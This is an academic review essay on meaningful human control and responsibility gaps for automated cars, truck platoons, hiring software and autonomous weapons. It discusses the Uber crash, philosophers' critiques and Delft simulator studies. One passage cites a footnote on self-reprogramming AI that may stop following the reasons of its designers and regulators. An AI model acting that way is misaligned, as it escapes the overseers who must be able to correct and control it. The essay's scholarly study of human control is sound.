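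The tracking condition covers more people, because the proximity scale includes goals only remotely connected to driving the car. Uber intended to develop its technology by testing features on public roads before they were safe. Arizona's authorities allowed the tests because they wanted to attract technology companies. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci conclude that Uber and the authorities both bear some moral culpability, at least at first sight, and that both owe the victim's relatives and the public an explanation.

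The tracing condition concerns what each of these people was capable of. It is meant to prevent scapegoating, as when a company blames an operator it never properly trained for failing at a task that people do badly. It is also meant to prevent impunity, which arises when no single person has all the capacities that tracing requires. For public agencies, it implies that civil servants must themselves understand the systems they use and not leave this to contractors.

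The paper does not argue enough for the step from influence to blame. Arizona's wish for investment helped to bring about the crash, but culpability requires intention, knowledge or control. Whether the state's officials are culpable depends on what they knew about the risks. A map of whose goals shaped the car's behaviour gives investigators a list of people to question, but it does not show what those people knew.

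The case is also an odd illustration of a gap, because if Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are right, several people were to blame for the death and the law held only one of them responsible. Critics of the whole idea of responsibility gaps make much the same point.

### Doubts about the gap in blame

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Danaher (2022) summarises the argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*: if we can trace a harm to some person, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine is not a fitting target either, then nobody is responsible, and it is a mistake to demand that somebody be. Tigard's article responds to Matthias and appeared online ten months before the paper on the four gaps.

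Tigard's argument is persuasive for pure accidents. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci are worried about avoidable crashes, in which nobody is responsible because of how people set up the system. Tigard may be right that blaming someone afterwards would be a mistake, but it could still be a good idea to make sure someone has the knowledge and control to prevent the next crash. The argument is weaker still against the public accountability gap, because a citizen whose benefits suddenly stop is entitled to ask the agency why, whether or not anyone did anything wrong.

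In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) answers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci directly, but only on blame. Königs imagines an engineer who builds a highly autonomous vehicle, cannot predict what it will do, and sends it out without trying to reduce the risks. It injures bystanders. The engineer is clearly to blame, however autonomous the vehicle was. The same goes for anyone who is reckless or malicious. So if gaps exist, they arise only when everyone took due care, and Königs challenges those who believe in them to say when a machine's autonomy excuses someone who would otherwise be blameworthy.

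Königs then quotes Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's claim that people who can avoid blame will have less incentive to behave well. If careless people are never in a gap, they can still face blame, punishment and claims for damages, so they still have an incentive to behave well. Königs adds that it may be fair to make people pay for harm they caused even when they are not to blame, which would answer the worry about compensation.

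This is a strong reply to the argument from incentives, but it has two limits. Königs assigns all the work to one engineer to set aside the problem of many hands, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci see as a source of much of the trouble. Königs expects some of the findings to carry over, but does not show that they do. The reply also assumes that we can tell who was careless. This is easy when an engineer makes no effort, but much harder when a company has tested a car for years and there is no agreement on how much testing is enough.

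### Control gaps

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp proposed in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023) that philosophers should stop worrying about responsibility gaps and worry about "control gaps". Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, add an argument that the older idea is incoherent. They define a responsibility gap as a case in which blame is fitting although no human being can be blamed. Their argument runs:

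1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
2. If there is a reason to do something, it must be possible to do it.
3. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to blame someone, and there is no gap.

They think people see gaps where there are none because they overlook that a harm can be a blameless accident, or indirectly the fault of designers, manufacturers or regulators who may be far from the scene.

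The argument succeeds against their definition, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci do not need that definition. In their culpability gap everyone has a legitimate excuse, so there is no contradiction in saying that blaming any of them would not be fitting. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci do need to explain why such a case is bad if nobody deserves blame, and the idea of a control gap offers an explanation.

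An agent has a control gap when its actual control over its actions falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate, exposing others to unacceptable risk. A drunk driver has one, and so does a car that nobody has trained to handle foreseeable hazards. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio had used the phrase more narrowly, to describe the 2016 Tesla crash. The people who design, build and regulate a machine have a duty to close the gap, even if no accident happens.

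Veluwenkamp and Hindriks list four ways to do this: meaningful human control, turning the machine into a genuine moral agent, adding safety barriers, and restricting where it operates, for example by keeping drones away from built-up areas. Their criticism therefore leaves the theory as one tool among several, with the new purpose of reducing risk. The duty they propose, to close control gaps, also resembles active responsibility, the form of responsibility that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci thought others had neglected. They don't discuss the 2021 paper, and their argument doesn't affect the doctor's or the welfare agency's duty to explain.

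Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, replaces the single concept of a responsibility gap with two. An "epistemic responsibility gap" is a difficulty in finding out who is to blame, while a "control misalignment" is a wrong distribution of control. The split is useful because better records and investigations help with the first problem, whereas the second requires giving control to different people or changing the machine. In the Uber case, control misalignment seems the better description if the company relied on an operator to catch failures that she was badly placed to catch. Neither concept clearly covers the patient who wants to know the reasons for a diagnosis, so the fourfold division still includes problems that this one leaves out.

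### Too many people who must answer

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that AI produces an abundance of responsibility. By responsibility, Kiener means answerability, the duty to explain and justify oneself, which is close to moral accountability. On this account, a person is answerable for a harm, even without being at fault, if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. Kiener's model is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver owes the parents an answer, even if he can only say that he did his best, and we would be appalled if he shrugged and said it had nothing to do with him.

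Kiener then imagines Carol, who writes software that makes a car speed up when the road looks clear, and Dan, who fits the car with fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly in the wet. One foggy day the software mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road, the car accelerates, the tyres lose their grip and the car crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Carol and Dan are both answerable, and with a real car, testers, regulators and many others are too. There are too many people to hold them all to account, and singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

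Kiener doesn't cite Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, but this argument applies to their second gap as well as to blame. It doesn't close that gap, because Carol may have a duty to answer and still be unable to say why the software misread the fog. Kiener accepts that an answer can be short and need not explain the technology. Such an answer may be enough for a grieving family who want acknowledgement, but not for a patient deciding whether to have an operation.

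Abundance is a more serious problem for the analysis of the Uber crash. Applying the tracking condition added a company and a state government to the list of those responsible, and a fuller map would add more. The tracing condition requires at least one suitable person but provides no way to choose among fifty, or to divide responsibility between them.

### Whom ordinary people blame

*In the loop, out of sync*, an anonymised abstract for a 2026 conference, describes two experiments on how laypeople assign responsibility. Participants read about a hospital's AI triage system that misclassified a patient, who died as a result. They rated how responsible the AI, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it were.

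In the first experiment, with 260 people, the nurse either had to authorise each decision, could step in when necessary, or had no control once the system was running. Participants made little distinction between a nurse who authorised decisions and one who could step in, although lawyers and regulators treat that difference as important. Removing the nurse's control changed the ratings of all three human parties, the nurse's most of all. The AI's rating stayed the same throughout.

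The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system satisfied the tracking and tracing conditions. When it violated them, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible. The effects were clear but modest, accounting for about 2 per cent of the otherwise unexplained variation in ratings for the IT staff and 3 per cent for the board. The violation made no significant difference to the ratings of the nurse or the AI. Because the system either satisfied both conditions or violated both, the results can't show which of them mattered.

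So when a system is badly designed, people hold those higher up responsible, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would want, but they still hold the nurse responsible too. This may be the scapegoating that tracing is supposed to prevent, or participants may have thought the nurse should have noticed the error anyway.

The ratings don't show which of these readings is right, because whether the nurse deserves blame depends on what she knew and could have done. If she had no real chance of spotting the mistake, other people's blame does not change that. Some philosophers give ordinary reactions such as resentment a central place in responsibility, and *Responsibility gaps and technology* identifies the significance of these reactions as one of the main questions still dividing the two sides. But even on such a view, people can resent someone who turns out to have a good excuse. The researchers themselves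 distinguish the question of who is justly to blame from their own question of whether the public will accept the rules. A hospital that follows the theory and excuses the nurse may have to explain its decision to people who still think she is responsible.

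## The theory applied to automated cars and autonomous weapons

Like the nurse, the driver of an automated car deserves blame only if they knew enough and could have acted differently. The Delft team tried to give engineers a way to score this judgement. In the paper that brought the project's results together, published online in July 2022, Santoni de Sio and colleagues use the proximity scale to examine tracking and a scoring tool called the evaluation cascade table to examine tracing.

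The same six people had developed the table in earlier work on crashes. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020), in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, examined the Tesla and Uber crashes and a third, in which a Tesla hit a parked police car in California in May 2018. In each case the car was steering and controlling its own speed, and the driver was supposed to watch the road and step in when needed. But people who only monitor a machine tend to lose track of what is happening around them, and they react slowly when they have to take over. The makers therefore expected the drivers to do something people do badly. The Uber operator was in an especially weak position. The computer calculated 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed to brake, but emergency braking was off and the system could not alert her.

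### The evaluation cascade table

The table has four aspects. Its users give each person involved a score for each aspect on a six-point scale, with 5 as the top score. The team tried it on a dual-mode vehicle:

| Aspect | Question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Operational control | How far does anyone operate the vehicle? | 5 |
| Human involvement | How far is a person involved? | 4 |
| Understanding | How well can a person understand and use the system? | 2 |
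| Moral awareness | How well does a person understand their moral responsibility for it? | 2 |

The scores combine in three steps:

1. For each aspect, take the highest score that any person achieves.
2. Going down the table, compare that score with the result so far and keep the lower of the two.
3. The result in the last row is the final score for tracing.

A vehicle's overall score can therefore be no higher than the score for its weakest aspect, and this one scores 2 out of 5. It was easy to say who or what was operating the car, but nobody understood well enough what the system would do in practice, or their own responsibility for it. A low score is a warning that a responsibility gap may follow, but it doesn't show that anyone is to blame. Designers can start with the row where the score drops.

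The scoring rule has a flaw. Tracing requires the same person to meet every condition, but the highest scores can belong to different people. Suppose a car's designer gets 5 for understanding and 1 for moral awareness, while its driver gets 1 for understanding and 5 for moral awareness. If the first two aspects also score 5, the car gets a perfect 5. Finding each person's lowest score and then taking the highest of those would fix this, and the car would get 1.

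The first row is also confusing, because the rule counts only human scores but Santoni de Sio and colleagues give the 5 for operational control to the car's automated system. If only human scores counted, a fully automated car would get zero in the first row and so zero overall, however well its designers understood it. That would contradict the theory, which allows meaningful control without a human driver.

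The numbers also remain personal judgements, and the team accepts that responsibility will always have a qualitative side. Calvert and Mecacci tried equations as well, for an automated car that gradually learns to overtake a cyclist safely without arriving late. They could include only what they could quantify, which left out, for example, how a society's values affect the risks it will accept.

### Supervision and driver education

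Engineers usually classify automated cars on a scale from SAE International, a standards body. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches constantly. At level 3, it does all the driving under set conditions, but the driver must take over when prompted. Daniel Heikoop and others in the Delft team compared what drivers must do at each level with what they can do, and found the most serious mismatch around level 3.

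They also held a discussion with 11 Dutch driving examiners, who complained that nobody is responsible, or feels responsible, for making sure people understand the assistance functions in the cars they buy. The examiners wanted these functions to be intuitive and easy. They did not want monitoring to become a main part of driving, or even a part of driving lessons, because monitoring takes extensive training and a temperament that not everyone has.

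Santoni de Sio and colleagues still conclude that society should try to train people to use automated cars properly. The examiners' objection implies that training has limits. Lessons can teach drivers what a car cannot do, which would raise the score for understanding, but they are less likely to keep someone alert through an hour in which nothing happens. A remote supervisor could take over some of the driver's work, but the team warns that supervisors may face new and more complex tasks.

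The evidence on drivers was limited, partly because of the pandemic. The team had prepared a large simulator study of how people with different personalities respond when a car asks them to take over, but had to settle for two studies with one participant each, in which the researchers tested themselves. In a questionnaire of 120 people, personality made little difference overall to how much they trusted automated driving. This gives little support to the team's idea of adapting cars and training to individual drivers.

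Drivers' intentions did not always match what they then did, a preliminary result that complicates tracking. A car that follows a driver's intentions will sometimes behave differently from one that follows the driver's habits, so someone has to decide which the car should follow.

### Trucks in a platoon

A truck platoon is a convoy in which the following trucks copy the first one automatically. In *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning* (2018), Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues argue that only the lead driver has meaningful control, although every truck has a driver behind the wheel. The trucks may be just 0.3 seconds apart, too close for a person to react in time. The truck ahead blocks almost all of a following driver's view, and a driver can need more than 30 seconds to get ready to take over.

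They imagine a platoon heading for the port of Rotterdam. The lead driver has had bad experiences with the signposted exit and decides to skip it without telling anyone. A few other drivers notice, grab the wheel and leave the motorway in time. The rest follow him and end up manoeuvring in a provincial town. The head of the company fires everyone who arrives late, arguing that each of them could have turned the wheel.

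Calvert and colleagues think he has the wrong idea of control. The following trucks responded to their drivers' proximal reasons, such as the intention to steer, but not to their plan of reaching Rotterdam. The trucks were designed this way, with only the leader setting the route. Even the drivers who took the right exit were not in meaningful control. They were lucky, because their trucks would have carried them past it too if they had been slower to notice.

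Their suggested remedy is for each truck to follow the leader only while the leader's plans are compatible with those of its own driver. In the story, the trucks would then have left the motorway by themselves. This is an early version of Mecacci's view that more automation can bring more human control, and it works well for choosing a route.

The judgement about the lead driver is less convincing. He controlled the platoon if only the drivers' reasons count, but the platoon did not respond to the company's reason, which was to deliver the cargo on time. Under the two rules that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio published a year later, the delivery plan would probably have overridden his dislike of the exit. The theory does not specify whose reasons are relevant, so it leaves open whether the platoon was under meaningful control.

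### Cars among pedestrians and cyclists

In a city, automated cars also affect people who never chose to deal with them. Pedestrians judge from small cues whether a driver will stop, and an automated car may not give the cues they expect. Some may learn that these cars always brake and walk out in front of them.

Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, start from three remedies discussed by the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids. They argue that each remedy reduces human control or puts it in the wrong place:

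- **Cars could imitate human drivers**, including their habit of speeding. The designers would then in effect be making speeding legal, which is a decision for elected lawmakers. A person who breaks a traffic rule in an emergency can also explain to a judge why it was necessary, and it is doubtful that a car could be accountable in the same way.
- **People could adapt to the cars.** Drivers might have to accept speed limiters, and pedestrians might wear devices that buzz to warn them of danger. This takes decisions away from individuals, and it is especially unfair to pedestrians.
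- **Cars could hand difficult situations back to their drivers.** The driver would regain the wheel, often without being able to use it well, and manufacturers could shift the blame for accidents onto the driver.

Mecacci and colleagues propose first asking who should control each part of the traffic system, then combining the three remedies accordingly. This explains the problem with imitation better than a debate about whether cars should copy people or people should copy cars. But it does not eliminate the conflicts of value, which they claim only to reduce. For example, a law requiring speed limiters moves control from drivers to lawmakers, and people who object to the limiters will say that lawmakers should not have this control.

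In 2022 they also doubted that cars in the foreseeable future would have the moral sensitivity to judge when breaking a rule is justified. There is less reason for that doubt now that language models have responded to stated human reasons in the cyclist experiments of Suryana and colleagues. The point about lawmakers still holds, because a car that breaks rules sensibly would still be following its designers' judgment of what is sensible.

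### Four properties for designers

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, turned tracking and tracing into four properties that designers of any AI system can work on. Mecacci is not among the 13 authors, but van den Hoven is, and they build on the 2018 theory:

1. **A moral operating domain.** Engineers already specify the roads and weather that an automated car can handle. Designers should also specify the situations in which a system ought to operate. A hammer can injure someone, but that is not an acceptable use of it.
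2. **Compatible representations.** The people and the AI in a system need appropriate representations of what they are dealing with, and these have to fit together.
3. **Responsibility matched to ability and authority.** Nobody should carry more responsibility than their power to control the system justifies.
4. **Explicit links to responsible people.** It must be possible to connect what the AI does with the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

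One of their two example cases is a company that uses software to select job applicants. The software scores recorded interviews by facial expression, choice of words and tone of voice. Its developers trained it on current employees' interviews and performance reviews. The company sets the pass mark but gets no explanation of the scores, and applicants never see theirs.

The company has authority without much ability, since it can change the pass mark but cannot tell why the software rejects someone. Better explanations would help, but they would not settle whether a person's facial expressions should affect their chance of a job at all, which is a question about the moral operating domain.

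The third property also avoids the flaw in the cascade table. It compares each person's responsibility with their own ability, so a well-informed designer cannot make up for a driver who doesn't understand the car.

### How far researchers have tested the ideas

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), George, Suryana and colleagues based a questionnaire on the four properties and gave it to 24 people in a driving simulator. The participants overtook slower traffic on a country road at a fixed 50 km/h. In one mode, the driver and the automation applied force to the steering wheel at the same time. In the other, a push from the driver switched the automation off, and it came back on only after the driver had eased off for more than a second. On every automated drive, the car failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered towards a collision without warning,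 so the driver had to prevent the crash.

After each drive, participants rated statements such as "I felt responsible for the driving task" from 1 to 10. The more the driver's steering had conflicted with the automation's, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Participants also felt less in control when the wheel resisted them, while gentle guidance in the direction they wanted to go had a positive effect.

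The result fits the idea of tracking, but it is modest. The participants were 23 to 36 years old and came from the student and research community in Delft, and George and colleagues present the study as preliminary evidence for their method. They also measured whether people felt in control, and a driver may feel in control of a car that will not respond to them in the next emergency.

Suryana's doctoral thesis, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, defended at Delft in June 2026, adds interviews with experts and studies of people who use partly automated cars. Its simulator experiment appears to be the same one, so it is not a second test. Suryana concludes that behavioural data can capture some aspects of tracking, but that nobody can infer tracing from behaviour alone. The theory would lead us to expect this, since sensors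 can record that a driver grabbed the wheel in time, but not whether the driver understood the car or was lucky, like the truck drivers who caught their exit.

One proposition that Suryana defended with the thesis is that operators will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. If that is right, a car that feels safe weakens its driver's sense of responsibility, and drivers will supervise less well as cars improve. Another proposition is that nobody will ever hear a system described as "fully under meaningful human control".

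*A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (Calvert and Zgonnikov, 2025) reports that cars already on the road do badly by this standard. It describes a workshop where 11 experts from universities, applied research, industry and government agreed that drivers' control at levels 2 and 3 is "often not meaningful". Drivers trust the automation too much, and some do not know which mode the car is in. Manufacturers exaggerate what their cars can do, and driving tests still concentrate on traditional driving. The experts thought it unrealistic to expect a level 3 driver to step in when needed. They proposed regularly reassessing drivers and having safety certificates also cover software updates.

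This is expert opinion rather than measurement, though it agrees with the crash analysis and the driving examiners. It is weaker evidence for the theory itself, because the workshop opened with a presentation on meaningful human control, and Calvert and Zgonnikov concede that people can recognise these problems without the concept. They think the concept's advantage is that it covers technology, human abilities and social values together. The people who produced this evidence also have ties to the theory. Calvert and Bart van Arem, both members of the original team, supervised Suryana's thesis, and Santoni de Sio sat on the committee.

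### Autonomous weapons

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss weapons in only a few passages of their 2021 paper. One is the example of the soldiers who know their duty but lack the training for it or give in to their superiors. The cascade table could miss this problem because its last row is about whether people understand their responsibility, and these soldiers do. But they lack the capacity to live up to it, which the 2021 definition of tracing requires.

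Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give a similar military example, in which a commander with enough knowledge and training knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission and it unlawfully kills civilians. They say that others can reasonably blame this commander, as well as the car company's manager.

In a footnote, they name systems that may not be compatible with meaningful human control. Some operate in places whose moral features are too difficult for a machine to interpret, such as "present-day battlefields". Others, including "science-fictional artificial general intelligence", can reprogram themselves in ways that may not demonstrably follow the reasons of their designers, regulators or users.

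That wording is from May 2021, before researchers were testing general-purpose language models as drivers, and "science-fictional" now sounds dated. The argument doesn't depend on the word, because it applies to any system, however general its intelligence, that can change itself so that nobody can show whose reasons it follows. The remark about battlefields depends more on the state of technology, and could stop being true if machines became better at telling civilians from soldiers.

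The footnote and the commander are hard to reconcile. If a weapon cannot track the relevant reasons on a battlefield, it is not under meaningful human control. Yet the commander who sends it there is to blame, so there is no gap in culpability. This supports Königs's point that a machine's autonomy never excuses recklessness. It also suggests that the best reason to demand control over weapons is to prevent unlawful killings, ahead of having someone to blame for them.

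Mecacci and colleagues discuss weapons briefly again in their paper on mixed traffic. They argue that placing an operator in the "kill chain", the sequence of steps that leads to an attack, does not ensure control, because the operator has little time and incomplete information, the way a system presents its information can bias the decision, and people tend to accept what a machine proposes. In the 2024 handbook, Abbink and colleagues, including Mecacci, give the similar example of a drone pilot who has a split second to decide on a strike and relies heavily on the system's recommendation. Others wrote the handbook's chapters on soldiers' accountability and the duties of states.

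Many lawyers and military specialists nevertheless define control through the operator. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, reviews several of these definitions. Jonathan Kwik's framework focuses on the operator and leaves out almost everyone else. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini require a person who can stop a failing weapon, be held accountable for it and make the moral decision. They would use "if-then" rules to decide how much control each mission needs, based on the weapon's purpose, where it will operate and how. In some cases a person would confine the weapon to a fixed area, while in others they would have to supervise it throughout or control every critical step.

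Merel Ekelhof objects that military decisions involve many people, who can exercise control without any direct link to the weapon. This is close to Mecacci's position. A definition based on the operator would overlook the superiors who put pressure on the soldier, but both of these positions include them. According to Calvert, the two sides agree on some basics, such as the need for weapons to be predictable and reliable, but a lack of progress has frustrated attempts to put meaningful control into practice. Rules about operators are easier to apply, because an officer can check before an attack whether a weapon will stay inside its permitted area. It is much harder to check whether a whole chain of command responds to the right reasons.
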